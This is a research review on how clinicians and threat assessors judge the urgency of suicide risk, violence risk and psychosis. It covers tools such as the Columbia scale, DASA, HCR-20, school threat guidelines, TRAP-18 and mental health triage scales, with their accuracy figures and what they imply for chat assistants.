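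In *PsyGUARD* (Qiu, Ma and Lan, 2024), three psychology students used similar categories to sort Chinese counselling messages and social media posts. The 11 classes included passive thoughts, active thoughts, plans, preparation, attempts and self-injury. Agreement (kappa) was between 0.51 and 0.57 in the trial rounds, and rose to between 0.74 and 0.82 after the team discussed the disagreements and revised the classes. It stayed above 0.7 in the main round, where the team's rule was to send any batch below 0.6 back for revision. The improvement suggests that clear definitions and training help a good deal, and that human reviewers and models would need more than a list of category names.

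### What the levels predict

Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022), in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, used the national death register to follow 18,684 consecutive patients of Stockholm's only psychiatric emergency department. The best threshold for predicting suicide was question 3, which covers thoughts about how to carry out a suicide. Patients at or above this threshold had four times the odds of dying by suicide within a week as patients below it. About a fifth of patients had missing answers, which the researchers estimated statistically.

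| Time since screening | Suicides | Had scored 3 or higher | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 13 | 7 | 0.72 |
| 1 month | 30 | 16 | 0.69 |
| 1 year | 107 | 44 | 0.62 |

The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died by suicide had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with ties counted as half. Chance would give 0.5. The screener therefore predicts suicide modestly better than chance, and its predictive power weakens over time. At the same threshold, specificity was about 76%, so the screener flagged roughly a quarter of the patients who did not die by suicide.

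Suicide is so rare, even among these patients, that a fourfold increase in the odds still leaves the risk low. Of the 3,776 patients with a recorded score of 3 or higher, 7 died by suicide within a week and 37 within a year, which is about 1%. A much better test wouldn't solve this. Bjureberg and colleagues imagine one with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. With 13 suicides among 18,684 patients in the first week, its positive predictive value would be

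$$\frac{0.95 \times 13}{0.95 \times 13 + 0.05 \times 18{,}671} \approx 1.3\%$$

The scale's developers describe these results more favourably. Columbia University's *Columbia Screen Robustly Predicts Death by Suicide in Swedish ER’s* (2021) refers to 67 patients who died by suicide after a positive answer. That number seems to be the sum of 7, 16 and 44, which counts anyone who died in the first week three times. The correct figure for the year is 44 of 107.

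*Suicidal ideation is insensitive to suicide risk after emergency department discharge* (2021) used the same screener with adults who came to a Denver hospital's emergency department, most of whom were not there for psychiatric care. ACLP's *Suicide Risk Screening Tool in Emergency Departments ‘Inadequate’* reports that about one in 300 of those who screened positive died by suicide within 90 days, and that most of the suicides were among patients who had screened negative. A positive result still indicated a raised risk (Gandhi and Simpson, 2021, *Journal Article Annotations*), but the screener missed many deaths at every follow-up from 30 days to a year.

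The screener may be better than these figures suggest, because care that prevents a death makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. In Stockholm, doctors immediately admitted 51% of high-risk patients, against 28% of low-risk ones, so the effect could be real, but the study can't show how large it is. Among patients at or above the threshold, 24 of those admitted died by suicide within a year, against 13 in a similarly sized group who were not admitted. Doctors presumably admitted the patients they were most worried about, so the higher number of deaths isn't evidence that admission did harm.

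### The case against sorting by predicted risk

The Columbia screener's results are consistent with those of *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017), which pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research. It found that risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved over that period. Past attempts may still be among the best indicators available, as Saltz and Leibowicz's primer says, but they are too weak to identify the individuals who will die.

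Most of the studies in the meta-analysis tested one factor at a time, and the average follow-up was nearly ten years. It therefore provides little evidence about whether someone who reports a plan for tonight is in danger tonight.

Critics also object to what happens to people who score low. In Stockholm, 63 of the 107 people who died by suicide within a year had scored below the threshold. This can happen even when the screener works as intended. Roughly three quarters of all the patients scored below the threshold, so although each had about half the risk of a patient above it, together they accounted for more deaths. People's circumstances also change. Those who died within the year did so an average of 125 days after screening, when their earlier answers may no longer have reflected how they felt.

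The label "high risk" can also be misleading. *Management of suicidal risk in the emergency department* describes a screener for young people that defines high risk as a predicted chance above 10% of an attempt within three months. A teenager just over that threshold has almost a 90% chance of making no attempt in that time. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people labeled high-risk may suffer undue harm in the mental health system after their acute distress has passed, and that people labeled low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never mentioned.

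In its 2022 self-harm guideline, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, tells staff not to use risk scales, or labels of low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. It also tells them not to use either to decide who gets treatment or who goes home.

### Needing help now

The usual reply is that describing what a person needs now is different from forecasting their death. The man in the first section who had decided to kill himself that night needs someone with him, even if 99 out of 100 people in his position would survive the year. In its own alternative, NICE similarly asks staff to focus on the person's needs and on keeping them safe.

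The question then changes from whether this person will die to what should happen next, and by when. This still involves some prediction, because saying that someone can't wait until tomorrow is a prediction about tonight. In Stockholm, the screener's threshold picked out only 7 of the 13 people who died within a week. But a present need is easier to check than a distant outcome, because the person can be asked about it, and a mistake does less harm if the response is a conversation rather than a locked ward. Based on their Stockholm results, Bjureberg and colleagues would use the screener to decide whom to assess more fully or offer a safety plan or a follow-up call, but not as sufficient grounds for admission.

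An assistant should still ask the ordered questions and act promptly when someone describes intent, a plan or recent preparation. But it should not treat a low level as a sign that the person is safe. "No deadline" should mean only that nothing they have said so far calls for action by a particular time. The assistant also should not use the level to decide who gets basic help. Staff using the ASQ form are instructed to give crisis-line details to every patient, including those who screen negative, and an assistant could do the same for anyone who raises the subject of suicide.

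Some clinicians have tried sorting suicidal patients by the kind of problem they have rather than by level of risk. In *A first study on the usability and feasibility of four subtypes*, six raters read the written conclusions from 25 emergency cases and assigned each case to one of four types, such as suicidality that arises from depressive thinking or from turmoil in the person's life. All six agreed on only 8 cases, though more than two thirds of them agreed on 21. The types might be more useful than a label like "moderate risk" for deciding what would help a patient, but they don't indicate how soon the patient needs that help.

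### Ranking people who are waiting

Text and chat crisis services have to rank people when more write in than counsellors can answer. Crisis Text Line, an American service, uses a machine-learning model to scan people's opening messages and move those who seem most at risk to the front of the queue.

Published results from Sahar, an Israeli chat service that handles more than 40,000 conversations a year, show how hard the most urgent cases are to find. Its counsellors labelled about 17,000 conversations, about 81% as no suicide risk, 18% as general suicidal thoughts, and just under 1% as imminent risk, meaning that the person was likely to act within hours or days. Researchers trained a language model to first pick out the conversations with any suicide risk and then separate imminent from general risk. It found 81% of the general-risk conversations, and 53% of its general-risk flags were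 correct. It found 39% of the imminent-risk conversations, and 43% of its imminent-risk flags were correct. The imminent-risk figures are rough because the test set contained only about two dozen such cases.

The model had the whole conversation, whereas a service ranking its queue has only the first few messages. Early messages are much less informative, especially when the person doesn't mention suicide directly. On conversations without explicit suicidal terms, the model scored about 27 out of 100 after a fifth of the messages and about 53 by the end, on a measure that gives extra weight to sensitivity.

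Errors in a risk score do less harm when the score is used to order a queue than in most other uses. Suppose 20 people are waiting and a counsellor becomes free every three minutes, so the last person waits an hour. If the model moves that person up to fifth place, they wait 15 minutes, and the 15 people they overtake each wait three minutes longer. A false alarm causes the same three-minute delays, but it would do far more harm if the service sent the police based on the same score. A bad ranking does the most harm to someone in danger whom the model misses, because everyone wrongly flagged as high risk then goes ahead of them.

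### Self-injury, passive thoughts and plans

Some people injure themselves with no wish to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain. Saltz and Leibowicz treat this as distinct from suicidality, although the two often occur together and self-injury raises the risk of later suicidal behaviour. But their primer places self-injury at the start of a spectrum that continues through passive thoughts and planning to an attempt, so a designer could easily conclude that self-injury is a mild form of suicidality. The Columbia scale separates the two by limiting Question 6 to acts meant to end the person's life, and its youth form lists self-injury without suicidal intent separately, as a risk factor.

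An assistant needs to assess suicidal intent and injury separately because they can call for different levels of urgency. A wound may need emergency treatment even if the person had no wish to die, while someone with no injury may be planning to attempt suicide that night. The assistant would have to ask about both and act on the more urgent answer. If it treated every mention of self-injury as a suicide attempt, it would also misunderstand many users.

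Passive thoughts are far more common than plans. Qiu and colleagues labelled 1,379 messages as passive thoughts, 155 as plans and 22 as preparation. A single response to all of them would either treat passive thoughts as emergencies or give people with plans too little help. Researchers also disagree on where passive thoughts belong. *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*, a systematic review, found that most studies of the Columbia screener counted a wish to be dead as a positive result, but one did not.

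A passive remark in a chat also carries less information than the same answer in an interview. A patient who says "yes" to question 1 and "no" to question 2 has denied any thoughts of killing themselves. When a user types that everyone would be better off without them, nobody has asked about such thoughts yet, so the assistant can't put that user at the low end of the scale until it asks.

When someone is actively planning suicide, the missing information is usually the date. A plan for tonight and a plan for an anniversary two months away both reach question 5, and the screener has no separate question about timing. An assistant would need to ask, because only the plan for tonight is clearly an emergency now. The later plan still calls for help the same day, since the person could bring it forward.

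## How do clinicians and threat assessors judge the risk of violence?

Suicide screening works by asking people about their own thoughts and plans. This works less well for violence, because someone who means to hurt another person has more reason to hide it. Assessors therefore rely more on behaviour, records and what other people report. What they need to find out also depends on where they work. A nurse on a psychiatric ward needs to know whether a patient might hit somebody before tomorrow, while a team planning a patient's release is concerned with the coming months. School staff who hear of a threat need to know whether the student involved is preparing to attack a specific classmate.

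| Tools | Question | Time span | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brøset Violence Checklist, DASA | Will this patient become aggressive? | Next 24 hours | Behaviour that staff have just seen |
| HCR-20 | How great is the risk, and what would reduce it? | Months | History, recent symptoms, future circumstances |
| Virginia school guidelines, TRAP-18 | Is this person moving towards a particular attack? | Until the concern is resolved | The threat, signs of preparation, witnesses |

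### The next day on a psychiatric ward

The Brøset Violence Checklist has six items: confusion, irritability, boisterousness, verbal threats, physical threats and attacks on objects. Staff score each as 1 if present and 0 if absent. *Effects of Implementing the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability*, a Danish study, gives the standard actions for staff to take based on the total score. A total of 0 means low risk. At 1 or 2, the risk is moderate and staff should take preventive measures. At 3 or more, they should take those measures immediately and activate their plans for managing an attack.

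The Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression (DASA) works the same way with seven items: irritability, impulsivity, unwillingness to follow directions, sensitivity to perceived provocation, anger when staff deny a request, negative attitudes and verbal threats. Hospitals divide the scores into risk levels differently. *Interventions following a high violence risk assessment score*, a Finnish study, counts a score of 1 as moderate risk, but under the standard cut-offs in *Violence risk prediction in mental health inpatient settings* (Moscovici, Farrokhi and colleagues, 2024), the same score is low risk.

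Moscovici and colleagues compared 88,124 daily DASA scores from 3,819 patients at a Toronto hospital with what happened in the next 24 hours. They counted each patient's first violent incident, which could be verbal aggression, property damage or assault.

| DASA score | Scores recorded | Followed by an incident | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 (low) | 69,634 | 217 | 0.3% |
| 2–3 (moderate) | 11,747 | 172 | 1.5% |
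| 4–7 (high) | 6,743 | 245 | 3.6% |

An incident was about 12 times as likely after a high score as after a low one. Still, an incident followed only 4% of high scores, and violence followed only about 5% of the very highest scores. A third of all incidents followed low scores, because low scores were so common. The area under the curve was 0.73, close to the Columbia suicide screener's figure for deaths within a week.

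As with the suicide screener, treatment probably makes the DASA look less accurate than it is. Staff gave unscheduled medication to 59% of patients with high scores and 14% of those with low scores.

Even trained observers can disagree about behaviour they observe directly. *Prediction of Disruptive Behavior over Time from Changes in Patients’ Global Functioning* cites a kappa of only 0.44 for the Brøset checklist. At the hospital in *Aligning Assessment With Intervention*, 40 of 107 documented injuries had a recorded Brøset score of 0, and another 16 had a score of 1. Staff may have recorded some of those scores carelessly, and some of the violence may have come without warning.

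These checklists would transfer badly to a chat assistant. It can't see a patient pacing or kicking a door, and several DASA items would fit any user annoyed by a refusal. On a ward, that irritability matters because the patient is near people they could hit.

### The coming months

The HCR-20 (Historical Clinical Risk Management-20) uses structured professional judgment, which means that assessors consider a fixed list of factors and then decide on a risk level themselves. An actuarial tool, by contrast, converts a person's characteristics into a probability. The current version of the HCR-20 has 20 items in three groups, as set out in Douglas, Hart and colleagues (2013), in *Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20*:

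- **Historical (the past):** violence, other antisocial behaviour, relationships, employment, substance use, major mental disorder, personality disorder, traumatic experiences, violent attitudes, and response to treatment or supervision.
- **Clinical (recent problems):** insight, violent ideas or intent, symptoms of major mental disorder, instability, and response to treatment or supervision.
- **Risk management (future problems):** professional services and plans, living situation, personal support, response to treatment or supervision, and stress or coping.

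*Risk factors for violence among female forensic inpatients with schizophrenia* gives the recent and future periods as six months each. It also cites a median agreement between raters of 0.65 (range 0.41 to 0.76).

The assessor rates whether each item is present and how relevant it is to this person's risk. The assessor then separately judges the risk of future violence, serious physical harm and imminent violence as low, moderate or high, without calculating a total score, and sets a date for reassessment. The assessor builds a management plan around the relevant factors, and no rating triggers a fixed action.

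Designers of assistants could usefully keep those three judgements separate too, because a single "violence risk" score could give the same rating to two men who pose different risks. One man gets into a scuffle most weekends and may be at high risk of future violence but low risk of seriously injuring anyone. The other has no record but may have decided to attack his former manager tomorrow.

### Why most people rated at risk are not violent later

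The best-known evidence on accuracy comes from Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*. They pooled 73 samples totalling nearly 25,000 people, who were followed for an average of about four years. For the four tools designed to predict violence, including the HCR-20, they counted anyone rated moderate or high as "at risk".

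Sensitivity was 92%, so the tools flagged nearly everyone who was later violent. Specificity was 36%, so they also flagged almost two thirds of the people who weren't. The median positive predictive value was 41%, meaning most flagged people did not go on to commit recorded violence. The median negative predictive value, the share of people rated low risk who were not later violent, was 91%.

Fazel and colleagues conclude that the tools are good at identifying low-risk people but shouldn't be the only basis for detaining or releasing anyone. The 91% is less impressive than it sounds, because a tool with this specificity rates few people as low risk. In a typical sample, where 32% were later violent, it would give that rating to only about 27 people in 100, and two or three of those 27 would be violent.

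As with suicide, the positive predictive value would be far lower in groups where the danger is rarer. With the same sensitivity and specificity and a base rate of $b$, it is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.92\,b}{0.92\,b + 0.64\,(1-b)}$$

At a base rate of 32%, this means 40% of flagged people would be true cases, close to the median in the studies. At a base rate of 1%, only 1.4% would be. If one chat user in 10,000 were going to commit serious violence, only about one flagged user in 7,000 would be a true case. Accuracy among chat users could be better or worse, but no plausible improvement would make most flags correct.

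Some apparent false alarms are people whose violence was never recorded. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of people discharged from secure hospitals, 47 of which measured violence and crime by new offences. In those 47, a man who hits his partner and is never reported would count as non-violent.

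Ogonah and colleagues found a pooled area under the curve of 0.69 for Version 2 of the HCR-20. The ten historical items alone reached 0.72 in three studies, so there is no sign that the recent and future items improve the forecast, although they may still help staff plan care. The evidence is weak, because Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias and found too few suitable studies of Version 3 to pool.

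*Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (Farber, 2025) compared how three criminologists and the September 2024 versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini rated ten invented cases. All used the HCR-20 framework, though the models did not have the manual. The models agreed with one another more than the criminologists did (0.79 against 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). The models also rated the cases as riskier, averaging 3.4 out of 5 against 2.8, and gave more weight to old violence and less to recent improvement. Because the cases were invented, there are no outcomes to show whose ratings were right. The models tested are also now old.

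### Transient and substantive threats

Threat assessment starts from something a person has said or done. The US Secret Service developed it to protect public officials, and schools adapted it after the shootings of the 1990s. Studies by the Secret Service and the FBI had found no usable profile of a school attacker, because many harmless students are also bullied, angry or depressed. They also found that almost all the attackers had told someone their plans beforehand, usually another student. *Overview of the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG)* (Cornell, 2020) describes the model that a University of Virginia group built on these findings.

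The guidelines separate transient threats from substantive ones. A transient threat doesn't reflect real intent to harm anyone. It may be a joke, a figure of speech or a burst of anger, such as "I'm gonna kill you" during a game. A substantive threat poses a continuing risk, which a team may recognise from planning, recruiting helpers or obtaining a weapon. A student who says "I'll get you next time" after a fight and then refuses mediation has probably made a substantive threat, although the words are milder than those in the game.

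A school team works through five steps:

1. **Evaluate.** The team records the exact words and interviews the student, the intended victim and other witnesses. If nothing suggests an intent to harm, it isn't a threat.
2. **Try to resolve it.** If the student gives a convincing explanation, retraction or apology, the threat is transient and the case closes, with support if the student needs it. If the team is unsure, it treats the threat as substantive.
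3. **Protect.** For any substantive threat, the team takes precautions, warns the intended victim, contacts parents and tries to resolve the conflict. A threat to hit or fight someone is "serious" and usually ends here.
4. **Investigate further.** A threat to kill, rape or severely injure someone is "very serious". It also leads to a mental health screening, a police investigation and a safety plan.
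5. **Follow up.** The team keeps in contact with the student and changes the plan if it isn't working.

About three quarters of cases are transient and fewer than a tenth are very serious, according to *Forms for the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines*. Agreement on whether a threat is transient or substantive is only moderate. In *Distinction between transient and substantive student threats*, researchers classified 148 written accounts and matched the school's decision 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. Some of the disagreement may be because the schools could interview people, while the researchers had only the text.

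The distinction between substantive and transient threats predicts who will attempt violence. *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,126 cases in Florida, of which 10.9% led to an attack. About a third of the substantive threats led to an attack, compared with less than a tenth of the transient ones. Most school attacks cause little or no injury. *BTAM* (Daviess, 2026), a summary of research on school threat assessment, describes a study in five states with 234 attempted attacks, of which 57 were averted, 102 caused no injury, 68 caused minor injuries and 7 caused serious ones.

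The distinction between "serious" and "very serious" threats reflects how much harm the student has threatened, but it does little to predict whether the student will attempt it. Across the two large studies that Daviess summarises, students tried to carry out about 30% of very serious threats and 22% to 33% of serious ones.

A transient label doesn't guarantee safety either. If 750 of 1,000 cases were transient and 7.5% of them led to an attack, while 250 were substantive and 30% did, there would be about 56 attacks after transient threats and 75 after substantive ones. Over 40% of the attacks would then come from cases the school had closed. Daviess recommends reassessing transient cases when new information arrives, and cites a Colorado student who killed a classmate and himself in 2013 after a team had rated him a low-level risk.

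Sorting threats more accurately can reduce punishment as well as violence. Cornell describes a randomised trial of 40 schools in which students who made threats were about four times as likely to receive counselling, and a third as likely to get a long suspension, if their school had been trained in the guidelines. The trial measured how schools responded to threats, so it can't show whether the guidelines prevented attacks.

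### Warning behaviours

The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18) covers attacks by people acting alone or in small independent groups. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) divides the protocol's 18 items into ten long-standing characteristics and eight warning behaviours. The characteristics include a personal grievance, an ideology that justifies violence, a career setback and a history of mental disorder. The warning behaviours are changes that may mean an attack is getting closer.

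Assessors mark each item present or absent and don't use a cut-off score. If only long-standing characteristics are present, they monitor the person, but a single warning behaviour calls for active management. Guldimann and Meloy present this rule as a hypothesis.

The definitions below are theirs, in shortened form. The other columns suggest what an assistant might see and what it would miss.

| Warning behaviour | Definition | What a chat might contain | What needs other evidence |
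|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack | A stated plan, or questions about a target | Purchases, travel, access to weapons |
| Fixation | Growing preoccupation with a person or cause, while work and social life decline | Repeated returns to the same person or grievance | The decline, as family or colleagues see it |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, or identifying with past attackers | Admiring remarks | Possessions, posts elsewhere |
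| Leakage | Telling a third party about an intent to attack | A statement of intent | What friends have heard |
| Last resort | A belief that violence is necessary and time is short | Desperation, a deadline | What has just happened in the person's life |
| Energy burst | More activity related to the target | More frequent questions | Movements and contacts |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, often to test oneself | Only what the user admits | Police records, witnesses |
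| Direct threat | A threat to the target or the police | A draft message | Whether the user sent it |

Fixation and energy burst are patterns over time, so an assistant that reads each message alone would miss them. It would also struggle to tell a plan from a fantasy, because the best evidence of preparation is usually outside the chat.

In a study of 111 lone-actor terrorists, at least 77% had shown pathway behaviour, fixation, identification and leakage. But a sign that is common among attackers can also be common among everyone else. According to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, the behaviours that best separate attackers from non-attackers are pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort. Fixation and leakage are missing from that list, perhaps because many people who never attack anyone are also obsessed with a cause or talk about violence.

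The absence of a warning behaviour isn't very reassuring either. Guldimann and Meloy report that investigators found pathway behaviour in 93% of thwarted attackers but only 72% of successful ones. Some of the attackers in whom they found none may have prepared without anyone noticing.

Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, reviewed 20 studies of the TRAP-18 and similar tools. Agreement between raters (kappa) ranged from 0.76 to 0.93 in research settings, but from 0.47 to 0.80 in one of the two field studies that measured it. TRAP-18 ratings correlated strongly with violence (0.62), but in every study people were rated after the outcome was known. A rater who knows that a man attacked may see preparation in an ordinary purchase. None of the studies tested whether a tool could predict an attack in advance.

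### When the same words mean different things

People write about violence for many harmless reasons. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that ChatGPT users discuss it in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts, and ask about attacks in the news. Keyword matching would flag a novelist who writes a killer's monologue containing a grievance, a named target and a deadline. It would also flag a student who asks why a historical assassin chose a particular day, and a tired father who writes that he could murder his teenage son for crashing the car.

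Dangerous cases can also be missed. OpenAI says that a message may look harmless until it forms part of a pattern, and that a user may pose an imminent danger without mentioning a target, means and timing. Staff can still misjudge a case after reading it. Van Dort recounts in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that OpenAI reviewed and banned the account of the suspect in the 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting months before the attack, but did not find a credible, imminent threat.

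Assessors of online threats consider more than the wording. In *Adolescents expressing school massacre threats online*, Finnish psychiatrists assessed whether each adolescent could carry out the threat and had begun preparing. They had access to medical files and to people close to the adolescent. An assistant usually has only the user's account, which may be dishonest, or sincere but mistaken if the user's anger comes from a delusion.

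The assistant can still do part of a school team's second step by asking what the person meant. The father will probably say he was exaggerating. If he instead describes what he plans to do when his son gets home, the assistant has learned something no classifier could have found in his first message. The school rule of treating every unresolved threat as substantive would be hard to copy, though. A school team sees a limited number of threats and can interview witnesses, while an assistant would have an unresolved case whenever a user ignored the question or closed the chat.

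Messages about violence can also come from victims. Suppose a woman writes that her former husband has learned her work schedule, waits outside her office and says he has nothing left to lose. Her message describes possible signs of fixation and last resort in his behavior. A system that records only "violence, high risk" could treat her as the attacker, when she may need urgent help to stay safe. The assistant has to establish who might hurt whom before it can decide what to do.

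## How urgent is psychosis, and how is that judged?

A user who tells an assistant that someone is following them may be right or may be psychotic. In psychosis, a person loses touch with reality. They may have hallucinations (most often voices that nobody else hears), speech too disorganised to follow, or delusions, which are fixed beliefs held despite evidence against them. Someone with a persecutory delusion believes that others are plotting against them, while someone with a grandiose delusion believes they have a special power or mission.

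Mania is a period, usually a week or more, of unusually high energy and an unusually high or irritable mood. People with mania sleep very little without feeling tired, talk fast, and may spend their savings or leave a job for some grand project. Severe mania can include delusions. An assistant could easily mistake early mania for enthusiasm, since the person often feels better than ever and isn't asking for help.

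Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, severe depression, dementia and physical illness can cause psychosis, but a diagnosis doesn't determine how soon someone needs help. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* that delusions differ in how firmly people hold them, how much they shape behaviour and how much distress they cause.

The *Statewide mental health triage scale* (2010), a manual for mental health services from the Department of Health in Victoria, Australia, includes two cases of paranoia that differ in urgency. Harry, 66, has believed for years that his neighbours are impostors sent to kill him. He has secretly thrown away his medication, has begun carrying objects he calls weapons, and has just told his son that he will take matters into his own hands. The manual suggests calling the emergency services. Isaac, 23,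 has had paranoid ideas for at least five months. He thinks people look at him strangely, and he gets aggressive in public but rarely goes out. The manual suggests an assessment within 72 hours. Isaac's doctor is still unsure what is causing his symptoms, but the triage clinician doesn't need to know the cause to judge how urgent either case is.

### Seven codes, from ambulance to advice

The Victorian scale has seven codes. Clinicians assign one at the end of an assessment, which is usually done by telephone. The *UK Mental Health Triage Scale* (2017) keeps the seven codes but allows longer waits for some of them.

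| Code | Example | Time limit, UK | Time limit, Victoria | Who responds in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Actions that endanger someone now | Immediate | Immediate | Ambulance, police or fire service |
| B | Very high-risk behaviour with disturbed thought or perception | 4 hours | 2 hours | Crisis team, hospital psychiatric team or emergency department |
| C | Rapidly increasing symptoms of psychosis | 24 hours | 8 hours | Crisis, hospital or community team |
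| D | Early symptoms of psychosis | 72 hours | 72 hours | Hospital or community team |
| E | Stable, but needs a specialist | 4 weeks | None set | Outpatient clinic or community team |
| F | Another service would suit better | None | None | The other service |
| G | Needs advice or information | None | None | The triage clinician |

The most urgent feature determines the code. Early psychosis is normally coded D, for example, but someone who also behaves very dangerously is coded B. Clinicians in Victoria must not use a lack of free appointments as a reason to choose a less urgent code.

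To choose between A and B, they consider whether someone at home can manage the situation for two hours, whether the person might leave or get worse, and whether a police visit would do more harm than good. The code therefore depends partly on who else is there, which an assistant doesn't know unless it asks. In another of the manual's cases, 14-year-old Bianca hears her dead mother's voice and takes it as an instruction to kill herself. The suggested code is C, but it would be more urgent if nobody could stay with her.

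Some of the categories differ only slightly. Both scales list "very high risk behaviour" with disturbed thought under B and "high risk behaviour" with disturbed thought under C, so in the UK the word "very" is the difference between a four-hour wait and a 24-hour one. *Recording referral-based activity*, guidance for English crisis services, condenses the UK scale into four priorities and lists a "rapidly worsening mental state" under the four-hour priority, although the UK scale allows 24 hours for rapidly increasing psychosis. By the guidance's estimate, only 1% to 2% of referrals to an open crisis service are emergencies, and 65% to 85% are routine.

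### Do clinicians choose the same code?

In the UK scale's reliability study, 66 triage clinicians from England and Wales rated 21 written scenarios based on real cases. The intraclass correlation was 0.997. This statistic is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the cases, so 1 would be perfect. But 0.997 is the reliability of the average of all 66 clinicians' ratings, and a real caller gets one clinician. For a single clinician, the figure was 0.856. The standard formula for averaging raters turns one number into the other:

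$$\frac{66 \times 0.856}{1 + 65 \times 0.856} \approx 0.997$$

With that many raters, even a poor single-rater figure of 0.48 would become 0.98. The study's other measure, Kendall's W, was 0.88, but it measures only how closely raters agreed on the order of the cases. Two clinicians could get a perfect score even if one always chose a code one step more urgent than the other.

Agreement about real patients may be much lower. In *Reliability and Validity of the Australian Mental Health Triage Scale*, Foster, Grupp‐Phelan and colleagues (2026) tested a different scale, with five levels, in the emergency departments of two American children's hospitals. Pairs of nurses independently rated 221 visits after ten minutes of online training. The intraclass correlation was 0.48 overall, 0.40 when both nurses had seven years of triage experience or less, and 0.70 when both had more.

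The five-level Australian scale separated patients whom the Emergency Severity Index groups together. Nurses had put 94% of the children at level 2 of the Index, while the largest group on the Australian scale, level 3, held 43%. There is also some evidence that the scale is valid, since children at level 1 used 1.9 times as many types of resource as those at level 5 when the count included psychiatric consultations, safe rooms, one-to-one observation and restraint. This evidence is partly circular, because staff watch or restrain a child for the same behaviour that leads to a high rating. Three quarters of the children had screened positive for suicide risk, so the study provides little evidence about psychosis in particular.

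### What makes psychosis urgent

Voices that give orders are among the clearest warning signs. The *Mental Health Triage Tool* (2024) for Australian emergency departments puts patients in its top category if voices command them to harm themselves or others and they can't resist. Some people hear commands for years and ignore them, so urgency depends partly on what the voices command and whether the person feels able to refuse.

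Psychosis is also more urgent when the person fears specific people, as Harry fears his neighbors, rather than a vague worldwide conspiracy, because there is someone in particular they could attack. People who attack in these circumstances may believe they are defending themselves, so an assistant should ask what the person plans to do for protection.

Delusions can also stop people eating or drinking. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who avoided water because he feared it would dissolve coded messages meant for him. One of the Victorian cases is an 81-year-old who refuses food and drink because she thinks something in them is making her ill. The suggested code is D, which means a response within 72 hours. That seems too slow if she is drinking nothing, because dehydration could kill her sooner. She may need medical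 care well before she needs psychiatric care. Several nights without sleep are another reason to act quickly, because sleeplessness is a symptom of mania and also makes it worse.

Sudden confusion suggests a medical cause. A person with delirium can't concentrate, may not know where they are, and often gets better and worse over a few hours. Infections, low blood sugar, medicines, and drink or drugs can all cause it. Most people with schizophrenia, by contrast, know where they are and what day it is. Fever, a recent head injury or a first hallucination in old age should also raise suspicion of a medical cause. The Emergency Severity Index puts newly confused patients at level 2, so an assistant would be wrong to send them to a counsellor.

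Psychosis after childbirth is rare (about one or two in every 1,000 births), but it can become dangerous within hours. It usually begins in the first few weeks, often in women with no history of mental illness. England's clinical guidance calls for an assessment within four hours. The Victorian manual uses a B rating for a woman with no such history who came close to harming her six-week-old baby and now seems detached.

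A first episode of psychosis is a reason to assess someone within days, even when nothing else is alarming. The person has no treatment, no care plan and no earlier episodes for a clinician to compare with, and longer delays before treatment tend to go with worse recovery.

### Why screening questionnaires can't replace triage

Questionnaires for early psychosis are designed to find people who should see a specialist in the coming weeks. The 16-item Prodromal Questionnaire, for example, covers experiences such as déjà vu, special meanings in advertisements and hearing whispers. A "yes" to six or more items leads to a longer interview. None of the items covers whether the person is safe tonight, so the score neither indicates an emergency nor rules one out.

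The questionnaire was fairly accurate among young Dutch adults who were already seeking care for other mental health problems, with a sensitivity and specificity of 87%. Even there, only 44% of the people it flagged had psychosis or a high risk of it. If it worked equally well outside clinics, in a group where one person in 100 was a true case, about 94% of its flags would be false. The real figure could differ because specificity may change outside clinics. Surveys suggest that roughly 7% of people have a psychotic experience at some point in their lives, and most of these experiences pass. Even among people whom specialists confirm as high-risk, only about a fifth to a quarter develop psychosis within three years.

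### When the user is the only witness

In each of the Victorian cases above, someone other than the patient made first contact, such as a son, a stepmother or a doctor. A call to Harry's wife then revealed what he was carrying. An assistant would hear only from Harry, who might not mention his medication or his weapons. He might only ask for help with his letter to the Prime Minister about the plot.

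The opposite mistake is to treat a true story as a delusion. Some people really are stalked, or watched by a partner or employer. Psychiatrists call this error the Martha Mitchell effect, after a woman whose accurate claims about Watergate were attributed to mental illness. An assistant that makes this mistake could discourage a victim from going to the police.

An assistant can often judge urgency without deciding whether the person's beliefs are true. Whether or not Harry's neighbours are impostors, it matters whether he has slept, whether he feels safe tonight, what he intends to do and who is with him. Clinicians on the telephone have more information than an assistant does, yet the Victorian manual tells them to be cautious about ruling out mental illness and to arrange a face-to-face assessment when in doubt.

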